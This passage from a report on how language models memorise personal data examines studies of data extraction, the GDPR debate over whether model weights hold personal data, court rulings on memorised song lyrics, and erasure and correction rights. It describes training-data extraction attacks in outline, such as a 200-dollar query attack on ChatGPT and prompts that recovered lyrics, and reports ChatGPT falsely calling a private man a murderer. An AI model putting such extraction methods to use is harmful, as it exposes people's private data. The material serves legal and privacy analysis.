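Luo and colleagues looked at 32 languages and models with up to 13 billion weights, and concluded that genuine memorisation of such details is rare. Their largest model reproduced 1.08% of the e-mail addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers when it had the preceding text. They then measured how much of each answer the prompt had already given away. In simplified form, the overlap is

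c = (length of the longest string that the detail and the prompt share) / (length of the detail)

If the text before a ten-digit phone number contains a fax number with the same first nine digits, the overlap is 0.9, and a model can get the phone number right by changing one digit. The average overlap was 0.90 for the e-mail addresses that the largest model reproduced and 0.50 for those it missed. When Luo and colleagues kept only the cases with little overlap, the success rate fell to nearly zero in every language. Given only a person's name and similar information, the models found the right e-mail address in at most 0.06% of attempts. About 80% of those correct addresses were Gmail addresses, most of them built from the owner's name.

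The two studies used different models and data, but they also disagree about which correct answers to count. Subramani and colleagues count all of them, while Luo and colleagues count only those that the model could not have worked out from the prompt. Luo and colleagues' strongest evidence for this filter is that the models also correctly gave addresses that were not in the training data, as long as the prompt contained enough clues. A weakness of the filter is that it discards addresses that a model may have memorised but that are also easy to guess.

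Makhlouf and colleagues help narrow the disagreement. Some of their prompts contained no name or digits, so the models had nothing to copy. The models still produced real addresses and phone numbers, and did so far more often when these were frequent in the training data. Guessing could explain some of the addresses, since many followed the pattern first name, dot, last name, and some of the phone numbers, since a company's numbers often start with the same digits. But guessing alone is unlikely to explain why the share of phone numbers recovered rose from 1.4% to 26.3% as the number of occurrences increased. Most plausibly, models memorise details that appear dozens of times in the training data and mostly guess the rest.

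Many of the guesses are wrong. In a comparable set of 5,000 queries, one model produced on average 1,632 different strings that looked like e-mail addresses, but only 27 were in the Enron data. Makhlouf and colleagues checked only that part of the training data, so some of the others may have been real too, though most were probably invented. Someone who sees a plausible address in a chatbot's answer therefore cannot tell whether it was leaked, guessed correctly or made up.

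Whether a model memorised someone's address or guessed it may not matter to that person, because strangers have it either way. The difference does matter for erasure. Removing the address from the training data helps if the model memorised it, but a model that can work out the address from a name will still be able to do so after retraining. Whether memorised details make the model itself personal data is a separate legal question.

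### What cleaning the data achieves

Repetition drives memorisation, so the obvious remedy is to remove duplicates. The figures from the Enron e-mails suggest that this helps most with addresses that appear many times. Cutting an address from 60 occurrences to 10 would move it from the group with a 27% recovery rate to the group with a 0.7% rate. Cutting it from 10 to one would lower the rate much less, and not to zero.

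Software that removes duplicate documents does not necessarily remove duplicate details. As Makhlouf and colleagues explain, an address in an e-mail signature can recur in every message and quoted reply. Each message is a different document, so a filter that looks for identical documents keeps them all. It also keeps different articles that mention the same person.

Developers can also search for personal details and delete them. Subramani and colleagues built better detectors for this purpose and ran them on the Pile:

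| Type of detail | Strings that the software flagged | Estimated number of real details |
|---|---|---|
| E-mail addresses | 16.4 million | 12.6 million |
| IP addresses | 7.8 million | 4.4 million |
| US and Canadian phone numbers | 1.3 million | 0.3 million |

Roughly three quarters of the flagged e-mail addresses were real, but only about a fifth of the phone numbers were. The rest of the flagged phone numbers were part numbers, book numbers and other strings of digits. A developer that deletes everything the software flags will also delete about 8 million harmless strings, which is tolerable in a corpus of 383 billion tokens. Missing real details is a more worrying error, but Subramani and colleagues checked only how many of the flagged strings were real, so nobody knows how much personal data would remain. Tools that use a model to recognise personal data are more accurate, but too slow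 for a whole training corpus.

Like the Apertus team's software, these detectors find only details with a fixed format, so they miss names and sentences such as "she has been on dialysis since March". In 2023, Nils Lukas and colleagues tested two defences: removing personal details, and differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can change a model. According to Luo and colleagues, the study found that some leakage remained despite these defences, and that it grew with repetition and model size.

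Cleaning the training data is still worthwhile because it is the only one of these measures that acts before the data reaches the weights, and it removes the repeated strings that are easiest to extract. It makes extraction less likely across a population, but it does not guarantee that any one person's data can't be extracted.

### The court report and the forum post

Marta Lind's court report is on 40 websites. If all 40 copies entered the corpus, the report would be in the group of texts that occur 14 to 49 times, for which the models produced 2.5% of the e-mail addresses. If the developer removed all but five copies, the rate would be about 0.3%. Removal tends to miss copies that a site has shortened or retitled, so the higher rate may be closer. Neither rate applies directly, because a court report is longer than an address and commercial models are larger than the ones in the experiment.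 A stranger who types only her name will probably not get the wording of the report, but someone who has the first paragraph might get some of the rest.

A model is more likely to have learned the fact behind the report than its wording. Differently worded versions all connect the same name with the same case, and a large model could learn that connection without being able to reproduce any of them. How well it does so depends partly on how common the name is. If dozens of people called Marta Lind appear in the corpus, the model will probably confuse them. A model that only loosely associates her name with a courtroom might also invent details, such as a conviction when she was acquitted, which would harm her at least as much as an accurate quotation.

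The forum post appeared once, and the models in the experiment recovered only 3 of 1,806 addresses that occurred once. On that evidence, a chatbot will almost certainly not recite the post to someone who asks about her. One of two weak points in this prediction is that a post written once may occur several times in the corpus. If other members replied to her between two Common Crawl snapshots, each snapshot contains a slightly different page with the same post, and a filter that removes only exact duplicates would keep both. Replies that quote her add further copies. With 20 such pages, the post would be in the same group as the court report.

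The other weak point is that a model could mention Marta Lind's illness without having retained her post, by guessing correctly from other things she has written, if someone supplies them. She would see the same answer in either case, so she could not tell whether the developer's model had retained the post. The developer is better placed because it holds the weights and can compute the probability of the post's wording without waiting for the passage to appear in an answer.

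## Whether a trained model contains personal data

Whether a model's weights are personal data does not depend only on how likely the model is to reproduce Marta Lind's forum post, which the developer can compute. If the weights are personal data, everyone who stores, copies, sells or runs the model is processing personal data and needs a legal basis, and her right to erasure can extend to the model. If they are not, the GDPR covers the training data and the chatbot's inputs and answers, but not the model itself. A developer could then delete its training data and keep selling the model, and she would have no claim concerning the weights.

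When a model answers a prompt, all the data held in its weights can influence the calculation. In its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025), Germany's federal data protection authority, the BfDI, asked whether that calculation processes the data even when the answer isn't about anyone. If it does, a provider whose model holds Marta Lind's data processes it whenever someone asks its chatbot for a cake recipe.

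### The Hamburg argument that models hold none

The data protection authority of Hamburg, a German city-state, took the clearest position against personal data in models in July 2024. In the Hamburg DPA's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper, it made two separate arguments. One concerns what the weights consist of:

1. Information is personal data only if it relates to an identified or identifiable person.
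2. A language model holds fragments of words and the numerical relationships between them.
3. Neither the fragments nor the relationships contain information about any particular person.
4. A model therefore holds no personal data, whatever means people have of questioning it.

The authority's example is an invented woman called Mia Müller. The software splits her name into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". During training, the model learns that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does (as in *Mühe*, the German word for effort), which is a fact about German rather than about her. The authority contrasts this with IP addresses, vehicle identification numbers and examination answers, which the Court of Justice has treated as personal data because they point to a particular person. It also cites the Danish authority, which compares a model to a statistical report.

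The other argument concerns the effort of getting data out:

1. Data is personal only if someone can identify the person by lawful means, without disproportionate time, cost and labour.
2. Extraction takes expertise, may be illegal if it overcomes safeguards, and yields text that only someone with the training data can confirm as genuine.
3. Even if researchers extract a person's details from a model, it is therefore doubtful that the model stores personal data.

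The argument from fragments fails at its third premise, because what is true of each part need not be true of the whole. A sentence about Marta Lind contains information about her even though none of its letters does. A model that gives a high probability to each successive token of a passage has retained the order of the tokens, which is how researchers could recover whole novels. The Hamburg authority is right that no key restores the complete training data, as a key would with an encrypted file, but that does not help a person whose sentence is among the few the model retained.

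The argument from effort is stronger, because it depends on facts that differ between models and change over time. In 2024 the authority believed that models typically reproduced training data only under targeted attack. It also played down the attack on ChatGPT that had cost researchers 200 dollars, because that sum covered the queries but not the researchers' expertise or the work of comparing the output with nine terabytes of text. Since then, some commercial chatbots have reproduced long passages when simply asked. A stranger also doesn't always need the corpus to confirm a result, and can, for example, ring a phone number that a chatbot has given.

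Other German authorities did not follow Hamburg. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, the authority in Baden-Württemberg considers that people may be identifiable from data coded as numbers, and expects providers to assess whether third parties can obtain personal data as output. The BfDI considers that models generally cannot be reliably and completely anonymised. *Do LLMs store personal data?*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls storage the wrong question.

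### The Board's test

In its 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board starts from the same rule as Hamburg, that one must consider all the means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone, but adds that training can leave personal information "absorbed" in the weights in mathematical form. Whether anyone can get it out depends on the model. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data:

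- (a) that someone extracts personal data directly from the weights
- (b) that someone obtains it through queries, deliberately or by accident

Information does not have to be accurate to be personal data. If a model produces a statement that wrongly connects Marta Lind with a conviction, that statement may be personal data.

The European Data Protection Board's test must be met "for any data subject", so a developer cannot rely on an average. A model may have memorised less than 1% of its corpus but nearly all of what one person wrote. The Board also places the burden on the developer, and if an authority cannot confirm from the documentation that the developer took effective measures to anonymise the model, it may conclude that the developer has breached its duty of accountability. Successful tests are evidence only of resistance to the attacks they covered. Output filters can reduce the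 likelihood of obtaining personal data through queries, but they may do nothing to reduce the likelihood of extracting it directly from the model.

One passage of the opinion could mean that the models behind most chatbots are not anonymous. The Board holds that a model cannot be anonymous if its developer designed it to provide personal data from its training, such as a model that imitates one person's voice, or any model meant to answer questions about specific people with such data. A general assistant that tells users who the French president is, without searching the web, seems to fit this description. A developer could reply that it designed the assistant to answer questions of all kinds and that facts about people are a by-product, but this is hard to maintain when users expect such answers and the developer tests for them.

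### Personal data for one company and not for another

In September 2025 the Court of Justice decided *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P), which concerned comments from former shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had passed the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of the names. The SRB had the key matching codes to names, but Deloitte did not. The Court held that such data is personal for a recipient only if the recipient can identify the people by means it is reasonably likely to use. The SRB still had to inform the people who commented of any recipients, because that duty arose when it collected the comments, which were personal data in its hands.

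*Language models with and without personal data* (2024), by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, had already applied the same idea to AI. It argues that whether a model contains personal data depends on who writes the prompts and sees the answers. Suppose a bakery runs a model that only turns order forms into invoices. Its staff cannot ask about Marta Lind, so the model may be anonymous for the bakery. The developer has both the corpus and the weights, so it can look her up in the corpus and test the model for her data.

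In July 2026 the Board set out how it understands the ruling, in a consultation draft titled the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Several points limit the bakery's defence:

- A company's means include hiring a specialist, so its own lack of skill does not make the data anonymous.
- If a company is reasonably likely to pass the data to someone who may be able to identify people, the data is personal for that company too.
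- A ban in a contract is not a ban by law, so a chatbot's terms of use cannot make the model anonymous.
- A ban by law usually counts, but not where evidence shows that the people concerned would ignore it.

The developer of an open-weight model can hardly rely on the ruling, because it cannot control who queries the model. The bakery is in a better position if it keeps the model private.

The ruling fits language models imperfectly. Deloitte had the comments but not the names, whereas a model that reveals something about Marta Lind usually gives her name too. The user's difficulty is getting the information out of the model. The relative view therefore matters mainly because people have different access to a model, from the weights themselves to a filtered chat window or a button that only produces invoices. The Board's 2024 opinion allows for this by accepting that an authority may reach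 different conclusions about a public model and one that only employees can use.

### The three criteria applied to a language model

The Board's draft guidelines set out three criteria for testing whether data is anonymous. Data that meets all three is anonymous. If it fails one, the controller must investigate further, but the data may still be anonymous.

| Criterion | What it rules out | The weights, seen as a file | Text that someone gets out of the model |
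|---|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | A unique combination of attributes that relates to one person | No rows, so nothing to isolate | A reproduced court report gives a name, a town and a date, which together fit only Marta Lind |
| No Linkage | Matching the data with information about the same person from elsewhere | Nothing to match | The text matches the 40 pages still online |
| No Inference | A specific and meaningful conclusion about a person | Depends on what prompts bring out | The model states that she appeared in court |

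A language model easily meets the first two criteria if nobody queries it. The Board treats models as data that represents correlations within the original information, and notes that attacks can turn such data back into records about individuals. The third criterion therefore decides most cases.

An inference is specific if it relates to one identified or identifiable person. It is meaningful if its use could affect that person's rights and interests and it relies on the tested data, not on general knowledge or facts about the population. If a model guesses someone's illness from messages that a user pastes in, the guess is specific, but the model could make such a guess about anyone, so it does not show that the weights contain that person's data. The answer itself may still be personal data.

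To tell the two apart, the Board proposes a comparison. Let D be the original data, D′ the same data without anything about Marta Lind, A the process that turns data into a model, S a statement about her, and z whatever the questioner already knows. The question is whether

P(S | A(D), z) > P(S | A(D′), z)

by a margin large enough to matter. Suppose a model trained on the court reports answers "a court case" in 30% of its replies to a question about why she was in the news, while a model trained without them does so in 2%. The difference can only come from data about her, so the weights relate to her. If both models give 2%, the answer is a guess.

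This is counterfactual memorisation applied to a person instead of a text, and it is just as impractical for a large model. The Board instead lets the developer either trace how the model reached the inference or show that general knowledge would have been enough. In practice, the developer might ask the same model about invented people with similar names and check whether its answers about Marta Lind differ.

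The Board also counts membership inference. Its example is an anonymised dataset about a rowing club from which someone can work out that a certain Alex is a member. Learning that a web corpus includes Marta Lind reveals almost nothing about her. But if a clinic fine-tunes a model on its patients' letters, learning that her letter was among them reveals that she was a patient.

A dataset counts as personal data as a whole if even one person in it is identifiable, unless the controller handles the anonymous part separately. Model weights can't be split this way, so if a model has memorised the life of one novelist, the GDPR applies to the whole model. But the Article 17 right to erasure covers only data about the person making the request. An authority considering a request from Marta Lind therefore has to ask both whether the model contains anyone's personal data and whether it contains hers.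 The developer may have to justify keeping and running the model because it contains the novelist's data, yet have no data about Lind to erase.

### Songs in Munich, photographs in London, a statute in California

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London ruled on a closely related copyright question, whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on.

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, sued OpenAI over nine well-known German songs. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court held that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025). OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on the lyrics. GEMA's lawyers had switched off web search and asked simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a given song were, and the chatbot returned recognisable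 versions.

OpenAI argued that a user can provoke almost any output. It demonstrated this with a riddle of 13 small tasks, such as naming another word for "breathless" or giving six times six as a number. Together the answers produced lines from two of the songs. The judges found the riddle very different from GEMA's plain questions. They ruled out chance as the reason the lyrics appeared in the output because the lyrics were too long and complex.

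The judges then rejected an argument close to Hamburg's, OpenAI's objection that nobody could point to a distinct record of a song in the model. They replied that the law requires no such record, and that it was enough that the model could generate probable sequences of tokens that recognisably reproduced the lyrics. An MP3 file, they reasoned, is still a copy even though it discards part of the music, and some JPEG images scatter their information across the file. They cited *The Files are in the Computer*, in which A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann argue that a model that can reproduce a work almost exactly must already contain a copy made in training, which extraction only reveals, since the user's short prompt does not supply the missing words.

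In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which developed the image generator Stable Diffusion. The High Court held on 4 November that the model was not an "infringing copy", because its weights neither stored nor reproduced Getty's photographs. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), from a journalists' union branch, describes the British ruling as directly contradicting the Munich court's approach.

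The facts explain much of the difference between the two rulings. According to *AI and Copyright Law*, a commentary by the German law firm Grünecker, Getty seems to have been unable to show nearly identical, memorised output, and it withdrew its claim about training. The Munich judges could see the songs reproduced in the output. Neither court had to rule on a model that has memorised some works but not others, which is the normal case. Cooper and Grimmelmann's argument covers that case because it applies to each work separately.

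Neither ruling is final. The High Court allowed Getty to appeal on this point in December 2025. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*, and MLex expects that appeal to depend on whether memorisation counts as reproduction (*OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question*). The Munich judges also mentioned a Hungarian case before the Court of Justice, C-250/25, which would clarify how to read the EU's copyright rules, according to a European Audiovisual Observatory summary.

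The Munich reasoning undermines the argument from fragments, because it shows that a court can find that a model's weights contain something without identifying where. It applies only partly to data protection. Copyright protects the wording of a text, but a statement that Marta Lind appeared in court has no protected wording and is only a few tokens long, so a model might produce it by guessing. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that the court also dismissed the songwriters' claim closest to hers, that the chatbot had violated their personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

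California settled the question by statute. Assembly Bill 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the state's consumer privacy act to say that personal information can exist in several formats, including "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". This definition depends on what a system can output rather than how it stores information, which avoids the Hamburg debate. However, the act excludes much information that people have made public themselves or that appears in widely distributed media. Under Californian law, a model could therefore contain personal information in principle, while information from newspaper reports and forum posts could fall outside the definition.

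### What "insignificant" can mean

Read literally, California's wording covers every language model because it sets no threshold. A model gives some probability, however tiny, to almost any sequence of tokens, so even one that has never seen Marta Lind's name is capable of writing that she has kidney disease. Under the European test, an insignificant likelihood doesn't count, but the Board gives no figure for "insignificant". The likelihood also depends on how many questions people ask.

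Suppose an authority decided that the total chance of someone obtaining a particular passage about her must stay below 1%. From the formula for repeated queries, one can work out how small the chance per answer has to be:

| Who asks | Number of questions | Highest permissible chance per answer |
|---|---|---|
| A few acquaintances | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| One person with a script | 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
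| An attacker on the scale of the 200-dollar attack | 25 million | 1 in 2.5 billion |

The figure of 25 million for that attack comes from the Hamburg DPA, and the attack's queries were not about one person. The same model could pass the test when acquaintances are asking and fail it when the attacker is. An authority must therefore decide how many questions to assume before it can judge the likelihood. The law excludes means that take disproportionate time, cost and labour, so the number to assume is the number a realistic questioner could ask within those limits. That number rises as queries get cheaper, and the Board expects AI agents to reduce the cost of such techniques further. For an open-weight model, the only limit is computing time.

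A correct answer may also be useless when it is mixed with many wrong ones. The EDPB's draft guidelines give the example of someone who infers the salaries of a company's employees and gets one right, but cannot tell which one. That does not identify anyone. If a chatbot names kidney disease in three answers out of 1,000 about Marta Lind, and other illnesses just as often, asking it another million times only makes it clearer that the answers are guesses. Asking more questions helps much more when the questioner can check the answers, as with a phone number.

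In a second Munich case, GEMA sued Suno, the developer of a music generator. On 31 July 2026 the Regional Court, in LG München I (2026), prohibited the company from storing songs in a model's parameters in Germany without GEMA's consent. GEMA's side had entered the original lyrics, a title and a style, submitting the same prompt 176 times for one song and four times for another. It then chose the output with the most striking similarity, and maintained that its other prompts had also led to infringing results. For a data protection authority, the full set of outputs would matter more than the closest match, because the Board asks about likelihood, and a passage that appears in most of 176 attempts is more likely to be reproduced than one that appears once.

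A workable reading of "insignificant" would therefore compare what a realistic questioner could obtain from the model and recognise as true with what the same questioner could obtain from a model trained without the person's data. No authority or court has adopted this reading, and the Board's opinion is strict enough to support a harsher one. But without some such comparison, every generative model would contain personal data about everyone, and an authority could learn nothing about a particular model from that finding.

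### Marta Lind's three traces

The court report about Marta Lind is the clearest case. Her name and the court appear together in about 40 copies, and a user can ask about her by name and check the answer against the pages still online. Nothing else in the training data links her to a court. If the developer's tests show that the model links her name to a court more often than it does invented names, the weights contain her personal data, at least in the developer's hands. This conclusion would be weaker if her name were common, because nobody could tell which Marta Lind an answer concerned.

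If the forum post appeared only once in the corpus, the model very probably does not contain it in the legal sense. A stranger would have almost no chance of obtaining it from the model and could not tell a true answer from guesses about the poster's health. If the corpus turns out to hold many copies, the developer has to test again. Either way, the post remains personal data in the corpus, and the developer must be able to show the authority why it believes the weights do not contain it.

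Her chats fall between the two. A single remark about her brother's divorce resembles the forum post, except that a stranger has no online copy to check an answer against. Her address may be different if she has typed it into dozens of letters the assistant helped her write. The provider can find out whether the model contains her data more easily than a scraper could, because it has her account and her exact words and can measure how readily its model completes them. For a company that only uses the provider's model to produce invoices, the same weights may well be anonymous, so a request about them would have to go to the provider.

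## What the rights to erasure, objection and correction require

A person whose data a developer holds can ask it to erase the data (Article 17 of the GDPR), to stop using it (Article 21) or to correct it (Article 16). With an AI model, such a request can concern four different things:

- The dataset: the developer deletes or changes the text it stores.
- The weights: the developer removes the text's influence from the trained model.
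- The outputs: the developer leaves the model as it is but stops the product from giving certain answers.
- Future training: the developer leaves the text out when it trains its next model.

A developer could delete a person's forum post from its dataset and truthfully confirm the erasure while its chatbot still uses a model trained on that post. CNIL, the French data protection authority, therefore recommends in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that developers tell people whether they took a request to be about the training data or the model, and what they have done about it.

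### Grounds for erasure and reasons to refuse

Nobody has a general right to have data deleted. The person needs one of the six grounds in Article 17, which the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a review of how organisations handle such requests, sets out:

- (a) The controller no longer needs the data for its purpose.
- (b) The person has withdrawn her consent, and the controller has no other legal basis.
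- (c) She has successfully objected to the processing, or has objected to direct marketing.
- (d) The controller has processed the data unlawfully.
- (e) EU or national law requires the controller to erase the data.
- (f) An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

Ground (a) is of limited help, because a developer that plans another model can say that it still needs its corpus. Ground (d) is the strongest for the forum post. CNIL gives the example of a person who points out that a dataset contains sensitive data about her to which no exception applies. The developer must then delete the data, without weighing its own interests against hers.

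The controller can still refuse if it needs the data for one of five reasons: freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation or public task, public health, archiving, research or statistics, or legal claims. Freedom of expression protects the newspaper that reported Marta Lind's case. A developer can try to rely on its users' interest in information, but that interest is much stronger for information about a minister than about Lind. The research exception applies only if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it, and deleting one post from trillions of tokens would do neither. If authors are suing a developer over its corpus, the developer may have to keep it as evidence, but that doesn't justify training on it again.

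The controller must answer a request without undue delay and within a month. It can take two more months if requests are complex or numerous, as long as it tells the person about the extension within the first month. If it refuses, it must give its reasons and tell the person that they can complain to a supervisory authority.

Under Article 19, the controller must also pass on any erasure or correction to everyone who received the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. CNIL suggests that developers log who downloads a dataset and use the licence to require recipients to carry out later erasures. For a model, it suggests a contract that requires users to run only the updated version. A developer that puts weights on a public download page without registration doesn't know who has them, so it can publish a notice but cannot contact the people who downloaded them.

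### Objecting to training, and correcting a dataset

The right to object exists only where the controller relies on legitimate interest or a public task. If the provider of Marta Lind's chatbot relied on her consent, she would withdraw it instead. Where the right applies, she must object on grounds relating to her own situation. Earlier guidance from the French authority CNIL, *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), mentions compromising photographs in a dataset and things that someone wrote online as a minor. The controller must then stop processing her data, unless it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override hers or needs the data for legal claims.

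A developer that passed the balancing test before training can still fail the one that applies after an objection. Before training, it weighed its interest against those of a type of person, such as a forum member. Now it must weigh its interest against Marta Lind's, and an ordinary commercial interest is hardly "compelling". She should usually win on the dataset, since the developer loses almost nothing by deleting one post. The developer has a much better case for the weights, because it might have to withdraw a product that millions of people use if it stopped using them.

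Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. CNIL's example for a dataset is a wrong annotation, such as a label that misdescribes the person in a photograph. A news report is harder to correct. If a higher court has reversed the judgment against Marta Lind, the 2012 report is still an accurate copy of what the newspaper printed, but it is incomplete as information about her. The developer could add a note on the outcome, but a note on one copy would have little effect on a model that also trains on the other 39 copies. Deleting all the copies is simpler and probably serves her better.

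### When the developer cannot find her

A developer may reply that it cannot tell which data relates to the person making a request. Under Article 11, a controller that does not need to identify people does not have to keep extra information just to answer their requests. If it demonstrates that it cannot identify the person, the rights in Articles 15 to 20, including erasure and correction, do not apply unless she supplies information that identifies her. Article 11 does not mention the right to object, in Article 21, but Article 12 lets a controller in the same position refuse objections too.

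The exception makes sense for a dataset of photographs in which the developer has blurred every face, but less for a text that names Marta Lind, since a search for her name would find it. But there may be several Marta Linds, and CNIL notes that a very large text dataset is hard to search by keyword. It suggests that the developer ask people for the addresses of the web pages concerned and index its dataset by address, as Common Crawl does. In 2024 CNIL told developers they must keep the address of every page they scraped. By 2026 it regarded this as one option, and required them only to pass on whatever information they had about their sources. A developer with poor records can therefore rely on Article 11 more easily than one with good records, although CNIL expects every developer to document its sources to some extent.

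It is harder still to find her in the weights. CNIL considers that, in general, developers cannot at present identify everything a model has memorised about a person without her help. It describes a way for the two of them to look together:

1. She uses the right of access in Article 15 to get a copy of the training data about her.
2. She gives the model part of that text and checks whether it supplies the rest.
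3. She sends the developer the prompts that seem to reveal her data.
4. The developer runs its own tests, ideally with a prepared list of prompts.
5. It confirms what it found, with examples of outputs. If it found nothing but cannot exclude memorisation, it tells her so.

This leaves much of the work to the person who knows least about the model. It would be fairer to ask her only for the web address and have the developer run the tests, since it has the weights.

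If a company connects its own documents to someone else's model, CNIL expects people to send requests about those documents to that company.

### Whether erasure has to reach the weights

If the tests show that the model has memorised the court report, the argument for changing the weights is that Article 17 covers personal data wherever the controller holds it. The weights would still contain some of Marta Lind's data even if the developer cleaned its dataset or blocked certain answers. Developers can contest this argument in three ways.

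One is to argue that stopping the outputs is enough. The best precedent is the Court of Justice's 2014 judgment in *Google Spain* (C-131/12). In 1998 a Spanish newspaper had printed notices about the auction of a man's property to recover social security debts, and a search for his name still led to them more than a decade later. The Court held that a search engine can be required to remove such links from the results for a person's name (delisting), even if the newspaper published the pages lawfully and keeps them online. For a curious stranger, a filter that stops a chatbot from answering questions about Marta Lind's court case has the same effect as delisting.

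Blocking a model's answers resembles delisting a search result in the harm it addresses, but a developer's position differs from a search engine's. In *Google Spain* the newspaper and the search engine were separate controllers, and the newspaper had its own reason to keep its archive. The Court left the archive alone and ruled on Google's own processing. A developer controls both the weights and the answers, and it has no archive that the public would want to consult. The EDPB notes that its guidance on search engines could be relevant "to a certain extent" to other controllers. That supports borrowing its criteria, such as whether the person plays a role in public life, but it does not make blocking an answer equivalent to erasing the data.

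The developer can also argue that retraining is disproportionate. Retraining from scratch is the obvious way to remove the text's influence, and according to Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, it is computationally infeasible in most cases. CNIL has moved towards the developers on this point:

| Question | CNIL in July 2024 | CNIL in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When should a developer retrain? | Whenever it is not disproportionate to the developer's rights | It is the most effective method, but the developer can use others if it is disproportionate |
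| Are output filters acceptable? | Not mentioned | Yes, if the developer shows that they are effective and that nobody can get around them |
| How does cost count? | As part of the developer's freedom to conduct a business, with most weight on how sensitive the data is | As one of two main factors, which includes computing, environmental, staff and financial costs |

CNIL illustrates the current approach with two example requests. In the first, a public figure asks a developer to erase him from a large language model that properly informs users about the roles of public figures. The developer may in principle refuse, because retraining is very expensive. In the second, an insurance model trained on real claims reveals the financial settlement of one claimant, who had not objected to being in the dataset, and the developer must in principle offer a solution. Marta Lind's case falls between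 the two because she is a private person, like the claimant, but her data is in a general model, like the public figure's.

The wording of the GDPR is a difficulty for CNIL. The legislature let controllers plead disproportionate effort in Article 19, on telling recipients, and in Article 14, on informing people, but not in the basic duty to erase in Article 17. CNIL gets around this by treating erasure from a model as essentially a consequence of the right to object, which involves weighing interests. That works for ground (c) but not for ground (d), where the developer had no right to process the data and a large training bill is partly the result of its own breach.

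The cost per person also depends on how many requests the developer counts together. If retraining costs €50 million, doing it for a single request is absurd, but for 10,000 requests it comes to €5,000 each. CNIL accepts that developers may retrain periodically and deal with many requests at once. Most large developers train new models regularly anyway, and leaving a post out of the next one costs very little. The practical question is therefore how long the old model may stay in service. CNIL recommends filters until the next training run, but also accepts them permanently where retraining remains disproportionate. It adds that, as techniques improve, developers may have to grant requests they can refuse today.

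Finally, the developer can argue that an objection works only before training, because Article 21 obliges a controller to stop processing and training has already stopped. ztfr.eu reaches a similar conclusion on technical grounds, calling the right largely theoretical once the data is in a trained model. The developer's argument succeeds only if the model is anonymous. Article 21 lets a person object "at any time", and if the weights contain her data, running the model is itself processing that can be stopped. The Commission's proposal for an unconditional right to object would not settle the point, since people would no longer have to give reasons but their data would be no easier to remove.

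Objecting early is still much better. According to Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, the European Data Protection Board expects scrapers to offer an opt-out before they collect anything. CNIL encourages shared technical solutions for this, such as rejection lists that developers check before collecting data. These measures help only people who know that a developer is about to scrape their data.

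If a model contains someone's data, the best reading of the text is that the right to erasure covers the weights, and that a filter is a temporary measure until the developer replaces the model. No court appears to have ruled on this.

### Two complaints about false statements

Two complaints by noyb, Max Schrems's organisation, could lead to a decision. The first is about ChatGPT giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure. Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) reports that Schrems confirmed he was that person. He asked OpenAI to stop the error and was told this was impossible. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI said it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts.

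noyb complained to the Austrian authority on 29 April 2024. The authority tried to settle the dispute, and in June OpenAI sent a reply to Schrems's request for access that noyb considered incomplete. In September the authority decided that the case was not for Austria alone. Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, and noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still listed it as pending around the end of that year.

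The second complaint is far more serious and concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to murder the third and was serving 21 years in prison. He had never been accused of any crime, but the answer gave his real home town and the right number of sons, and the age gap between the two boys in the story was close to the real one. According to noyb (2025), OpenAI replied to his complaint with a standard letter.

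The complaint relies on the accuracy principle in Article 5, not the right to correction. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and "fine-tune" the model so that its answers about him are accurate, to restrict the processing of his data in the meantime, and to impose a fine. It also tried to keep the case in Norway, arguing that OpenAI's Irish company was mainly a sales office and made no decisions about the model, but the Irish authority has led the case since June 2025. noyb listed it as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing it.

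A lawyer could question whether an invented story is Holmen's personal data at all. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that this depends on whether the statement appears to be fiction or fact. That seems right, and it counts against OpenAI here. If a user asked for a crime story and the murderer happened to have Holmen's name, few readers would take it as information about him. But Holmen asked a factual question and got an encyclopaedia-style answer that included his home town.

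Erasure is of limited use in this case because the model made up the murders, so there was no report of them to delete. Removing every genuine text about Holmen from the corpus could make such inventions more likely, since the model would have less accurate information about him. Fine-tuning it to answer correctly would require more training data about a man who never wanted to be in the model. A refusal to answer may be better than an accurate biography for someone like Holmen, while Schrems, as a public figure, has more reason to want the correct date.

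ChatGPT no longer produces the story about Holmen, which noyb attributes to its ability to search the web. This is a change in the product and does not show whether the model's weights have changed. A version without search might still generate a similar false story, and Holmen's original chat still exists.

### What happens to requests in practice

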